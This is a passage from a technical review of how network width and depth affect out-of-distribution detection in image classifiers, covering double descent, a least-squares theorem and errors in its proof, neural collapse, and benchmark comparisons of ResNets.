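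The transformer results are consistent with this account. The transformers learned fewer of the wrong labels than the convolutional networks, whose training error was below 0.01%, and both scores did show double descent on most OOD sets. But transformers differ from ResNets in many other ways, so a more direct test would compute the two scores on ResNets trained with correct labels, whose class clusters should be tighter.

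### Correct labels and ordinary training

When Ben Ammar and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, accuracy plateaued near the threshold instead of dipping, then continued to rise. AUROC against CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-O behaved similarly. Correcting the labels raised ResNet-18's best accuracy from 83.40% to 94.48% and also raised its AUROC. The accuracy gain was larger than the gain from the best narrow network to the widest one.

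Nakkiran and colleagues had seen the same plateau in test error on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 they found a peak even with correct labels. A dip in detection could therefore occur on CIFAR-100 without label noise, but Ben Ammar and colleagues used only CIFAR-10 for their runs with correct labels.

The share of wrong labels seems to matter a great deal. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) compared ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10% and 20% of labels corrupted, and found that more noise raised the peak in test error and moved it to wider networks. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) looked for double descent during training rather than across widths. With less than 2.5% of labels wrong, ResNet-18 showed no double descent at any width tested. Above that level, the effect was strong in the standard network (k = 64) and in a wider one. These results concern test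 error, but a dip in detection probably needs a similar amount of noise.

Jeffares and van der Schaar go further in *Position*, arguing that there is little evidence that double descent and several other much-studied phenomena occur in real applications. The experiments on width don't settle that, since they used a recipe designed to produce double descent. They do suggest that a dip would be most likely in a narrow network, such as one that has to run on a small device, trained for a very long time on badly labelled images. In that case, a network either smaller or larger than the one at the threshold might work better. A standard ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 is already well past the threshold.

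Classifiers trained with an ordinary ImageNet recipe usually still misclassify many of their training images, so the networks of Roady and colleagues were probably all below the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues would predict steady improvement in that range, so the improvement Roady and colleagues reported does not conflict with the dip on CIFAR-10.

### A theorem about least-squares classifiers

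Ben Ammar and colleagues also tried to prove that detection must deteriorate near the threshold, using a model simple enough to analyse. Each input x is a list of d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution. There are two classes. The true classifier computes the logit x·w\*, where w\* is a list of d weights, and a function φ turns the logit into a probability. φ is usually the sigmoid, φ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which gives 0.5 for a logit of zero.

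The training data are n inputs and their logits, with random noise of variance σ² added to the logits. The learner can use only p of the d features. It fits their weights ŵ by least squares, minimising the squared difference between its own logits and the noisy ones, and sets the remaining weights to zero.

The number of features p stands in for the width of a network, and the interpolation threshold is at p = n. With fewer features than examples, the learner usually can't match all the noisy logits. With more, infinitely many sets of weights match them exactly, and the learner takes the one with the smallest squared length. This resembles what happens when networks are trained. Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, prove that gradient descent reaches the same solution in a linear model if it starts from zero and takes small enough steps.

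To measure detection, Ben Ammar and colleagues define an ideal classifier f_OOD(x) = φ(x·v) with its own weights v. Its output should be close to the true classifier's for ID inputs and close to 0.5, meaning undecided, for OOD inputs. The OOD risk of the learned classifier f is its average squared distance from this ideal on both kinds of input:

R = average over ID inputs of (f − f_OOD)² + average over OOD inputs of (f − f_OOD)²

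A low risk means that the classifier is about as confident as it should be on familiar inputs and undecided on unfamiliar ones. The theorem states that there are positive constants c and C for which

c × G(n, p) ≤ average R ≤ C × G(n, p)

where the average is over random training sets and G has three cases:

| Number of features | G(n, p) |
|---|---|
| p ≤ n − 2 | p/(n − p − 1) × (U + σ²) + U |
| n − 1 ≤ p ≤ n + 1 | infinite |
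| p ≥ n + 2 | (1 − n/p) × V + n/(p − n − 1) × (U + σ²) + U |

V is the squared length of v on the features the learner uses, and U is the squared length of v on the features the learner leaves out.

The U at the end of both formulas is the error from ignoring some features. Ignored features also affect the training logits in ways the learner can't account for, so they act as extra noise, which is why U also appears with σ² inside the brackets. The fraction in front of the brackets is the variance factor, which measures how much fitting amplifies the noise. The term (1 − n/p) × V appears because n examples can't determine more than n independent weights, so the learner recovers only part of the signal.

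The formulas come from *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019), which derives the exact prediction error for ordinary regression with the same inputs. Ben Ammar and colleagues extended the result to a classifier with an output function φ and to OOD inputs, but obtained upper and lower bounds instead of an exact value.

### Evaluating the bound for 100 training examples

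The variance factor produces the peak. The table uses n = 100 and four values of p. Its last column shows the full value of G for one example with d = 1,000, noise variance σ² = 0.2, and a vector v whose squared length of 1 is spread evenly over all the features.

| p | Variance factor | Value | G in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50/49 | 1.02 | 2.12 |
| 90 | 90/9 | 10.00 | 12.01 |
| 200 | 100/99 | 1.01 | 1.91 |
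| 1,000 | 100/899 | 0.11 | 0.92 |

Going from 50 to 90 features increases noise amplification almost tenfold, even though the learner has more information about each input. With 200 features the amplification factor is back to about 1, and with 1,000 it is close to a tenth.

Noise has such a large effect near p = n because the training inputs barely vary in some direction. Suppose they vary by only 0.01 along one direction, and the noise in the logits is 0.1. Matching that noise requires a weight of 0.1/0.01 = 10 along that direction. New inputs vary by about 1 in every direction, so the large weight adds an error of about 10 to their logits. With far more features than examples, the learner can match the noise by changing many weights slightly, which adds much less error to the logits of new inputs.

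The curve in this example also has no useful first descent. A learner that uses no features has G = 1, which is better than with 50, 90 or 200 features and nearly as good as with all 1,000. Belkin and colleagues point this out for their regression model with randomly selected features. If the learner instead adds the most informative features first, the lowest error occurs at or below p = n, and the largest model is no longer the best. A ResNet learns its features during training, so neither order of selection matches it closely.

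### Problems in the proof

The proof in the appendix departs from the model when calculating how noise affects the fit. It uses x·v plus noise for each training logit, where v denotes the weights of the ideal OOD-aware classifier. The model uses the true weights w\* instead. This matters because a post-hoc detector works on a classifier trained without OOD information, and logits computed from v would already contain some.

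It is possible to redo the calculation with w\*. Let U\* be the squared length of w\* on the ignored features, and let D be the squared length of w\* − v on the features in use. Then the cases on either side of the threshold become

p ≤ n − 2: G = p/(n − p − 1) × (U\* + σ²) + U + D

p ≥ n + 2: G = (1 − n/p) × V + n/(p − n − 1) × (U\* + σ²) + U + (n/p) × D

The variance factors are the same, so the peak at p = n remains after the correction. The new term D is the error added by training on the true labels instead of the OOD-aware ones. With a fixed number of features, training on more ID examples doesn't shrink D, which makes sense, since those examples contain no information about how the classifier should treat unfamiliar inputs.

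The published formula is correct if v = w\*, and the definition of the ideal classifier tends to make v close to w\*. This is because ID inputs vary equally in every direction, so two linear classifiers can agree closely on them only if their weights are similar, provided the logits are moderate. When v is close to w\*, the ideal classifier can give the two classes equal probability on an OOD input only if the true classifier gives them nearly equal probability too. The theorem therefore suits OOD inputs that lie near the boundary between the two classes. It is much less informative about images that even a well-trained classifier confidently mislabels, such as the crab that Wang and colleagues saw classified as "clapping".

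A more serious problem is the infinite risk around p = n, which is impossible for a classifier that outputs probabilities. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so each of the two averages in R is at most 1 and R is at most 2. The error is in the lower bound. To show that c is positive, the proof averages over inputs whose p used features are all exactly zero. Such inputs have probability zero under a normal distribution, so the average is also zero and the argument gives only c = 0.

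No other argument could give a positive c for the sigmoid, because the sigmoid flattens out. Logits of 10 and 20, for example, give probabilities that differ by less than 0.0001. Very large weights can therefore make the error in the logits grow without limit while the error in the probabilities stays small or moderate. The upper bound holds as long as the OOD inputs have finite variance, because the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4. But an upper bound that goes to infinity does not prove that the risk peaks.

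The lower bound holds if the slope of φ always stays above some positive number. The simplest example is φ(z) = z, which means measuring the risk on the logits rather than the probabilities. That change, together with the correct training weights, gives a valid theorem with a peak at p = n. The theorem is then a fairly small step from the regression result of Belkin and colleagues.

### From risk in a linear model to AUROC in a network

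Even a corrected theorem would not directly concern AUROC. If the detection score is the distance of the output from 0.5, multiplying all the weights by ten changes the risk but not AUROC. Part of the peak in the formula comes from weights whose overall scale is too large, which does not affect AUROC. The direction of the weights does affect it, and near the threshold noise largely determines that direction. A lower AUROC there is plausible, but it does not follow from the bound.

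Ben Ammar and colleagues provide better evidence with a simulation. They fitted Gaussian distributions to two CIFAR-10 classes, drew 1,000 training examples from them, and took OOD inputs from a different Gaussian. Their classifier used a layer of fixed random weights to produce between 2 and 10,000 features, and they trained only the final layer. At a width of 1,000, where the number of features equals the number of examples, AUROC fell to about 50%. The outputs were often close to 0 or 1 for both ID and OOD inputs, so confidence no longer distinguished them. The scores separated the inputs less well at widths of 500 and 5,000 than at 100 and 10,000. In this case the risk and AUROC did deteriorate at the same width. The OOD risk of the trained ResNets also peaked as width increased.

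The peak does not always occur at p = n. In *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, Li and Sonthalia (2024) give cases of linear regression in which it occurs with fewer parameters than training examples, and they argue that its position depends on how the data vary in different directions. Real image features, unlike the inputs in the theorem, vary far more in some directions than in others.

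Fixed features may be the more important simplification. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) supports double descent for models with fixed features, including linear regression. But it questions an early demonstration in neural networks trained on handwritten digits, in which the second descent began exactly where the experimenters changed how they set the initial weights. By the paper's own measure of complexity, the larger networks were simpler than the smaller ones, and there was no double descent. Complexity may therefore not rise with width in a trained network, as it must in the theorem.

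The learner in the theorem also has no penalty on large weights. Belkin and colleagues cite a result by Trevor Hastie and others that choosing the best such penalty removes double descent from linear regression. Weight decay, which Roady and colleagues used on ImageNet, is a penalty of the same kind, so ordinary training might reduce or remove a dip even in networks close to the threshold.

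## Varying depth at a fixed width, and what happens to the features

The theorem and most of the experiments on CIFAR-10 concern width. Ben Ammar and colleagues also varied depth, and found that adding depth helped detection much less than adding width. They link the difference to how tightly the network clusters the features of each class.

### From one block per stage to ten

They fixed the width at k = 10 and built residual networks with four stages. The networks range from one block per stage to ten, with blocks added to the shortest stages first. A few others have fewer than four blocks in total, with pooling layers replacing the missing ones. They trained the networks as in the width experiments, including the noisy labels, but here the feature vector h has 80 numbers at every depth, so its length can't affect the comparison.

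ResNet-18 has two blocks in each of its four stages and reaches the interpolation threshold at k = 10. At that width, networks with fewer than eight blocks should therefore lie below the threshold and deeper ones above it. Accuracy and AUROC again showed double descent, and Ben Ammar and colleagues believe they are the first to report it for depth. The table gives AUROCs (in %) and their standard deviations for the best network below the threshold and the deepest network.

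| Detector | CIFAR-100 | SUN |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71.62 ± 0.65 → 68.84 ± 1.39 | 72.45 ± 0.99 → 69.23 ± 2.66 |
| Maximum logit | 70.66 ± 0.74 → 70.82 ± 2.16 | 72.57 ± 0.72 → 71.00 ± 2.86 |
| Energy | 69.43 ± 0.80 → 70.81 ± 2.17 | 71.81 ± 0.70 → 70.98 ± 2.87 |
| NECO | 70.85 ± 0.76 → 69.54 ± 1.07 | 72.83 ± 0.89 → 71.24 ± 2.12 |
| ViM | 71.14 ± 1.31 → 67.29 ± 1.70 | 71.86 ± 2.11 → 70.32 ± 4.91 |

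Across seven detectors and three OOD sets, the deepest network had a lower AUROC than the best of several shallow networks in 17 of 21 comparisons. Its four gains all came with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. The largest, 1.38 points with energy, is smaller than the standard deviation among the deepest networks. The loss of 2.78 points with MSP is harder to dismiss, although choosing the best shallow network biases the comparison slightly in favor of shallow networks. Extra depth brought no clear gain here, and it may have made MSP worse.

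Results for the deepest network also varied more between random starts. Ben Ammar and colleagues note that very deep networks train less stably and converge more slowly, so some of these networks may have trained badly.

Depth may help detection more when the network has more channels, since ResNet-34 had slightly higher AUROCs than ResNet-18 when Ben Ammar and colleagues varied the width of both, even with the noisy labels. The networks in the depth experiment had a width of ten channels, which is very narrow for a residual network, and one training label in five was wrong. The deepest has only about 1.5 million parameters, as many as a ResNet-18 with k of about 23, while the widest ResNet-18 in the width experiments has about 45 million. The depth results therefore don't show that only width helps detection, and they don't contradict the gains from depth that Roady and colleagues saw on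 ImageNet at k = 64.

### Neural collapse and NC1

Vardan Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse in 2020. When training continues long after a classifier has fitted its training set, the features of each class gather around the class mean. The class means end up at equal distances from the overall mean and at equal angles to one another around it, about 96° for ten classes. The weight vectors of the final layer line up with these directions, and the network in effect assigns each image to the nearest class mean.

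This could plausibly help detection. If the features of an unfamiliar image are at right angles to all the weight vectors, every product wᵢ·h is zero and each logit equals its offset bᵢ. If the offsets are also similar, the softmax probabilities are nearly uniform and MSP is low. Ben Ammar and colleagues list such right angles between ID and OOD features as another property that tends to develop during training. But the training loss involves no OOD images, so these right angles aren't guaranteed, and a tight cluster doesn't help if the unfamiliar image's features fall inside it.

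NC1 measures how far the features have collapsed:

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C

Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their own class means, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. The plus sign means a pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions where it is not zero. Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and C is the number of classes. A lower NC1 means the clusters are tighter relative to the distances between them.

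For example, suppose two classes have a single feature, with values 1 and 3 for the images of one class and 7 and 9 for those of the other. The variance within each class is 1, the class means are 2 and 8, and the variance between them is 9, so NC1 is (1/9)/2, or 0.056. If the values were 0 and 4 for one class and 6 and 10 for the other, the variance within classes would be 4 and NC1 would rise to 0.222. A boundary at 5 separates the classes perfectly in both cases, so NC1 can change while accuracy stays the same.

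With ten classes, the class means differ along at most nine directions, and NC1 measures spread only along those. ViM and Residual rely on directions in which the training features vary little, so NC1 may fail to capture much of what affects their results.

### Cluster tightness as an explanation

Widening ResNet-18 past the threshold roughly halved its NC1, from 1.35 to 0.687. Deepening the narrow network barely changed NC1, from 1.53 to 1.57, and deepening the plain CNN raised it from 2.37 to 2.71. Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest that extra capacity improves the learned features only if it tightens the clusters. The next table shows their figures alongside the number of comparisons in which AUROC rose.

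| Network | NC1 | Accuracy ratio | AUROC rose in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, wider | 1.35 → 0.687 | 1.08 | 41 of 42 |
| Swin, wider | 35.08 → 20.65 | 1.07 | 40 of 42 |
| ViT, wider | 29.52 → 12.71 | 0.89 | 37 of 42 |
| CNN, wider | 2.37 → 2.71 | 0.99 | 11 of 42 |
| ResNet, deeper | 1.53 → 1.57 | not given | 4 of 21 |

NC1 gets the general direction right in all five rows. Accuracy gets it right for ResNet-18, Swin and the CNN but not for the ViT, so only the ViT results support preferring NC1 to accuracy.

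The ViT had the largest proportional fall in NC1 but not the largest gain in detection. Its AUROC with MSP fell on most OOD sets, and its AUROC with energy gained less against CIFAR-100 than ResNet-18's or Swin's did.

Ben Ammar and colleagues also examined how the variance of the features is distributed over directions. In a collapsed network with ten classes, about ten directions should account for nearly all of the variance. The variance dropped steeply at the tenth direction in the wide ResNet-18 and Swin, but declined only gradually in the ViT and the CNN. They think this explains why neither the ViT nor the CNN reliably improves with width. Yet the ViT's AUROC rose in most comparisons, and its NC1 fell by more than half. The two measures of collapse therefore give conflicting results for the ViT, and NC1 fits its AUROCs better.

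NC1 also doesn't work for comparing different architectures. The widest ViT had an NC1 of 12.71 and detected SUN images with an AUROC of 70.50% using energy. The widest CNN had much tighter clusters by this measure, with an NC1 of 2.71, but its AUROC was only 59.73%.

Greater capacity can improve detection even when clusters don't tighten. The widest CNN had looser clusters than the narrow one, but its AUROC with MSP on iNaturalist rose from 66.19% to 72.07%, well beyond the variation between random starts. The evidence comes from four architectures, one main training set and noisy labels, so it supports at most a rough association between tighter clusters and the benefit of capacity. Ben Ammar and colleagues call for tests on more datasets.

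### Tightening the clusters directly

Deliberately changing the tightness of the clusters is a better test than observing it change with size. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, did this with networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Before the final layer they inserted a "projector", two layers whose fixed weights follow the symmetric pattern of neural collapse. They also added a loss term to keep the earlier layers (the encoder) from collapsing, and changed how those layers normalise their outputs. They then used the energy score to detect images from eight OOD sets.

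For ResNet-18, NC1 fell from 1.11 to 0.341 and FPR95 from 97.40% to 69.70%, although classification error rose slightly, from 15.38% to 16.14%. Detection can therefore improve without better accuracy. But a random score would have an FPR95 of 95%, so the energy score did worse than chance on the unmodified network. Part of the improvement may come from fixing whatever caused that failure, and it is unclear how much a detector that already worked would gain.

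A narrower comparison used VGG17, a convolutional network without residual connections. Scaling the projector's output to length one lowered NC1 from 0.579 to 0.393 and FPR95 from 68.93% to 65.10%, with almost no change in accuracy. This is better evidence that collapse affects detection, although the scaling also changes the logits used to compute the energy score.

Other results from the same experiments fit this pattern less well. A projector with one layer instead of two gave VGG17 a slightly lower NC1 (0.375) but a far worse FPR95 (87.37%). A wider projector gave the lowest NC1 of the three (0.320) and an FPR95 of 69.73%. In a small vision transformer, the full method raised NC1 from 2.467 to 2.748, yet FPR95 improved from 90.17% to 83.16%.

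Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found that tighter clusters can even worsen detection. Ray trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without center loss, a penalty on the distance between each image's features and its class centre. The penalty improved accuracy but lowered average AUROC from 94.83% to 93.66%. Ray's explanation is that very tight clusters reduce the margins between classes and distort the covariance matrix used to compute Mahalanobis distance. The difference is small, and the detector was not purely post-hoc, because Ray trained its last stage on images of house numbers from SVHN, which also supplied test images.

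*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) also argues that neural collapse helps classification but makes detectors miss simple structural anomalies. On this view, the compression removes information that a detector could have used.

The effect of collapse may therefore depend on the detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, computed eight measures of neural collapse for convolutional networks and vision transformers trained in several ways. Classifiers with similar measures tended to have similar rankings of detectors, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70, and the association remained after they controlled for performance on ID images. Detectors based on class centres or class boundaries did better in more collapsed networks, while scores based on gradients or on the overall shape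 of the training features did better where collapse was weaker.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used the eight measures to predict which detectors would suit a classifier without showing it any OOD images. Predictions fitted on VGG-13 networks also worked on ResNet-18, where choosing detectors this way made the shortfall from the best available detector 55–80% smaller than using the strongest single detector throughout. If making a network larger changes how far its features collapse, it may change both which detector is best and how well each one works. They also point out that collapse often occurs on the training images but not on test images, so a low NC1 on the training set may overstate how tightly new ID images will cluster.

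### Later layers and the tunnel effect

Research on individual layers may help explain why extra depth can add so little. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on each layer's features alone. In large networks, the probes reached nearly full accuracy well before the last layer. They call the layers up to that point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. The tunnel mostly compresses the features, and class clusters contract much as they do in neural collapse.

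The start of the tunnel is defined as the layer where probe accuracy reaches 95% of its final value. For ResNet-34, that was layer 20 on CIFAR-10 and layer 29 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. Adding layers to a plain fully connected network lengthened the tunnel but did not move its start from the fourth layer.

Width had a less regular effect. In ResNet-18, the tunnel began at layer 15 at a quarter of the standard width, and at layer 13 at both the standard width and twice that width. In ResNet-34, it began at layer 20 at the standard width and at layer 24 at the other two widths.

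In the sweep at k = 10, NC1 didn't fall as the network got deeper, as it should if extra layers mainly compress features. One explanation is that such a narrow network, trained on many wrong labels, needs most of its layers to fit the training set and has few left for compression. The later start of the tunnel in the narrow ResNet-18 is consistent with this, but nobody appears to have measured the tunnel in the networks of the depth sweep.

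Masarczyk and colleagues also report that the tunnel harms "out-of-distribution generalization", which they measured by training new probes on labelled images from unfamiliar classes and testing how well the probes distinguished those classes. OOD detection is a different task, in which a detector only has to recognise that an image belongs to none of the training classes. Accuracy on shifted data, such as blurred photographs of the training classes, is a third quantity, and a result about one of the three need not hold for the others.

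Detection can improve while generalization to new classes gets worse. Across the layers of a VGG17, Harun and colleagues found that stronger collapse went with better detection (a correlation of 0.77) but worse generalization (−0.60). In their modified ResNet-18, the projector detected unfamiliar images better than the encoder did (an FPR95 of 69.70% against 86.17%), but probes trained to classify those images made more errors on the projector's features (63.08% against 47.72%). Compression could produce both effects, because telling two unfamiliar bird species apart takes details that a classifier of other objects can discard, whereas detection only requires that the birds fall outside the known clusters.

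Not every network has a tunnel. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks and measured how well probes on each layer's features could classify unfamiliar images. Thirty-nine networks had a strong tunnel and four had a negligible one. More training classes, higher image resolution and data augmentation weakened the tunnel. The number of parameters per training image played only a minor role, and excessive depth did some harm. Among widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet, only ResNet-50 had a tunnel. Harun, Lee and colleagues warn against generalising from small datasets, and this applies to the depth sweep too, since CIFAR-10 has few classes and tiny images.

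### Features of wide and deep networks

A widened network differs from a deepened one, even when their accuracy is equal. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained families of ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and compared their layers. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the same pairs of images have similar representations in both layers.

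Very wide or very deep networks developed a long run of consecutive layers with almost identical features, called the block structure. With less training data it appeared in smaller networks too, so it depends on the network's capacity relative to the amount of data. A single direction accounted for most of the variance in the features in these layers, and deleting some of the layers barely changed accuracy. A deeper network may therefore have many layers that contribute little to classification. This resembles the tunnel, although the two lines of research define the redundant layers differently.

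Smaller networks of different depths and widths learned similar features at corresponding layers, but the features inside the block structure differed between training runs. Among ImageNet networks of similar overall accuracy, wide ones did slightly better on scenes and deep ones on consumer goods. Two networks with the same accuracy could therefore differ in which unfamiliar images they detect, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test detection.

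A follow-up, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022), traced the dominant direction to a small group of images with something simple in common, often the background colour. The images had blue backgrounds in one training run of a 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another. They produced unusually large activations in the affected layers, and a solid blue or white picture produced even larger ones. Leaving out the 10% of images that most strongly activated the dominant direction made the block structure disappear in all three runs examined.

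The block structure could matter for detectors such as GRAM that use inner layers as well as the last one. An unfamiliar object on a blue background might get an unusual score from one deep network and an ordinary score from another of the same size, depending only on the random initialisation. Nguyen and colleagues removed the block structure by penalising the dominant direction during training, without reducing accuracy on new images. Training the same deep network with and without that penalty and comparing the AUROCs would show whether the block structure affects detection.

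## Ready-made ResNets from 18 to 152 layers under different detectors

Researchers trained the networks in the experiments so far specifically to study size, but many engineers download a network that someone else has trained, often one of the five ResNets from 18 to 152 layers. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested nine detectors on 45 ready-made ImageNet classifiers, including ResNets of different depths. It found that detection did not steadily improve or worsen with size, and that the effect of size varied with the detector.

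### Counting misclassified images as detection errors

Zhu and colleagues argue that a detector should reject every image the network would label wrongly and accept every image it would label correctly, rather than separate known classes from unknown ones. The detector should therefore reject a photograph of a beagle that the network labels as a basset, even though both breeds are training classes.

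Four of their eight test sets (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures) contain only unseen classes. The other four show the ImageNet classes: the usual validation images, a newer collection (ImageNetV2), distorted photographs (ImageNet-C), and drawings, cartoons and other renditions (ImageNet-R).

The detection error rate (DER) is the share of test images that the detector wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects. If the network has accuracy a on a test set, then

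DER = a × r + (1 − a) × w

where r is the share of correctly classified images that the detector rejects, and w is the share of misclassified images that it accepts. DER99 is the DER at the threshold that accepts 99% of the training images the network classifies correctly. DER95 uses 95% instead. For unseen classes a is zero, so the DER is simply the share of OOD images accepted.

The table gives results (in %) for ResNet-50 with seven of the nine detectors. Each of the first two columns is an average over four test sets.

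| Detector | DER99, unseen classes | DER99, ImageNet classes | DER99, all sets | DER95, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 38.2 | 25.0 | 31.6 | 22.1 |
| KL-Matching | 42.0 | 26.9 | 34.4 | 21.8 |
| ReAct | 38.7 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 20.9 |
| Energy | 49.1 | 30.1 | 39.6 | 25.0 |
| ViM | 62.2 | 31.1 | 46.7 | 29.2 |
| GradNorm | 55.6 | 41.2 | 48.4 | 37.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.3 | 44.9 | 68.1 | 62.1 |

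MSP, the oldest of these detectors, had the lowest DER99, and ReAct the lowest DER95. The k-nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted more than 99% of the images from iNaturalist, SUN and Places on this network. Yet on SENet154, a larger convolutional network, it had a lower DER99 than MSP (24.79% against 28.71%). Zhu and colleagues conclude that any proposed detection method should include the choice of network.

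### No steady trend with size

ViM's DER99 was 46.66% on ResNet-50. On ResNet-101 it was 6.67 percentage points lower, at about 40.0%, and on ResNet-152 it was 1.92 points higher than on ResNet-101, at about 41.9%. MSP had a lower DER99 on ResNet-50 than ViM had on any of the three networks. The threshold mattered more than depth, because moving from DER99 to DER95 on ResNet-50 reduced ViM's error by more than 17 points.

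Detection did not vary any more regularly with model size in other network families. GradNorm got worse with larger DenseNets, which are convolutional networks in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Among the four sizes of Swin transformer (tiny, small, base and large), the k-nearest-neighbour score did worst on the tiny model, but it also did worse on the base model than on the small one.

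Across all the networks, higher accuracy tended to go with a lower DER99. ResNet-18 had the lowest accuracy in the capacity comparison and did poorly at detection, while the large vision transformer ViT-L16 was best at both. The exceptions depended on the detector. For example, MSP and ViM did better on ResNet-101 than on the tiny transformer ViT-T16, even though ViT-T16 was more accurate. GradNorm and the k-nearest-neighbour score followed the trend and did better on ViT-T16.

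A ready-made network usually comes from a single training run, so the 1.92-point difference between ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 could be due to their random starts rather than their depth.

### How accuracy enters DER99

Part of the link between accuracy and DER99 is arithmetic. The ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 in torchvision, the software library from which Zhu and colleagues took their convolutional networks, have ImageNet accuracies of about 69.8% and 78.3%. Suppose a useless detector accepts 99% of all images at random. Its DER on the ImageNet validation images would be

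ResNet-18: 0.698 × 0.01 + 0.302 × 0.99 = 30.6%

ResNet-152: 0.783 × 0.01 + 0.217 × 0.99 = 22.3%

The larger network does 8.3 points better even though the detector can't distinguish one image from another. Something similar happened with Mahalanobis distance on ResNet-50, where the DER99 on the validation images was 25.85%, slightly worse than the 24.4% that random acceptance would give at that network's accuracy of about 76.1%.

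The arithmetic explains only part of the results, because accuracy has no direct effect on the four sets of unseen classes. It also can account for little of ViM's improvement between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, whose accuracies on the validation images differ by only about 1.2 points. If accuracy rose by that much on all four sets of ImageNet classes, the eight-set average would improve by about 0.6 points under random acceptance, compared with the 6.67 points observed.

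DER99 also depends on how the scores of training images compare with those of new images. A larger network may fit its training images more closely and give them higher scores. The threshold then rises, and the detector rejects more new images, both ID and OOD. This could raise or lower the DER even if the network ranked new ID and OOD images as before, in which case AUROC would stay the same.

### Leaving out misclassified images reverses a ranking

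Misclassified images can also affect the ordinary measures. Zhu and colleagues compared MSP with GradNorm on ResNet-50, using FPR95 averaged over the four sets of unseen classes. MSP was 27.54 points worse than GradNorm when they counted all ImageNet validation images as ID, but 16.55 points better when they counted only the correctly classified ones. The network, detectors and OOD images were the same in both comparisons.

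The reason is that FPR95 sets the threshold so that 95% of ID images pass. Suppose the network misclassifies 24 of 100 ID images, roughly the error rate of ResNet-50. The threshold then rejects the five ID images with the lowest scores. With MSP, these are likely to be misclassified images with very low top probabilities, so the threshold is low and many OOD images pass. Without the 24 misclassified images, the threshold rejects about four of the 76 correctly classified ones. Their top probabilities are higher, so the threshold rises and fewer OOD images pass.

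GradNorm's threshold probably moves less, because GradNorm is worse at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. Its DER99 on the validation images was 25.55%, no better than random acceptance, while MSP's was 18.78%.

The same mechanism could make larger networks look better with MSP. A more accurate network has fewer misclassified images lowering its threshold, so its FPR95 can improve even if it is no better at separating correctly classified images from OOD images. GradNorm should benefit less from this, so an experiment on size that used only MSP might find a gain that would not appear with GradNorm.

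### Shallow networks on CIFAR

Kim, Lee and Chung (2022), in *What Matters for Out-of-Distribution Detectors using Pre-trained CNN?*, trained their own ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers and compared them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ResNet-18 performed best with MSP and ODIN. Across the detectors, greater depth did not reliably improve detection, and they recommend a shallow network. They don't give AUROCs for the individual depths, so it is unclear how much following that advice would improve detection.

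Kim and colleagues' result resembles the loss with MSP that Ben Ammar and colleagues saw when they deepened a narrow network. Kim and colleagues did not add wrong labels or narrow the network, so extra depth may fail to help on CIFAR for other reasons too. Their result contrasts with the improvement Roady and colleagues found on ImageNet, which has larger images and more classes.

Depth also makes detectors that use inner layers harder to run. GRAM needed so much memory that Kim and colleagues could not complete its tests on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

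Their other results show that the preparation of OOD images can strongly affect a comparison. A widely used version of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, contains artificial noise from the resizing software. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 99.63% with that version and 87.91% with one resized more carefully. MSP's AUROC fell only from 93.64% to 90.24%. A deeper network could therefore appear better or worse at detecting unfamiliar scenes because it responds differently to the noise.

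### Plankton networks with nearly equal accuracy

In most families of ResNets, accuracy rises with size, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) trained nine networks from scratch on photographs of 54 classes of plankton and other marine life, three times each from different random starts. Among the four ResNets, accuracy did not rise with size. It ranged from 94.92% to 95.42%, and the smallest network was the most accurate.

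The near-OOD images show 26 other biological classes from the same bay. The far-OOD images are of two kinds, bubbles and particles from the same bay and images from seven general collections. For each of 22 detectors, Han and colleagues' main results include the AUROC of only the best-performing network. The table lists these results for DICE, which computes the logits from only the most important weights, and for detectors described earlier. It omits ODIN, which Han and colleagues tried on only three networks. The far-OOD AUROCs in the table are for bubbles and particles, although Han and colleagues chose the best network by its average over both kinds of far-OOD image.

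| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy (%) | Best network on near-OOD for | Best network on far-OOD for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.69 | 95.42 | DICE (95.09), ReAct (93.72) | none |
| ResNet-50 | 25.56 | 94.92 | k-nearest-neighbour (94.85) | none |
| ResNet-101 | 44.55 | 95.06 | none | none |
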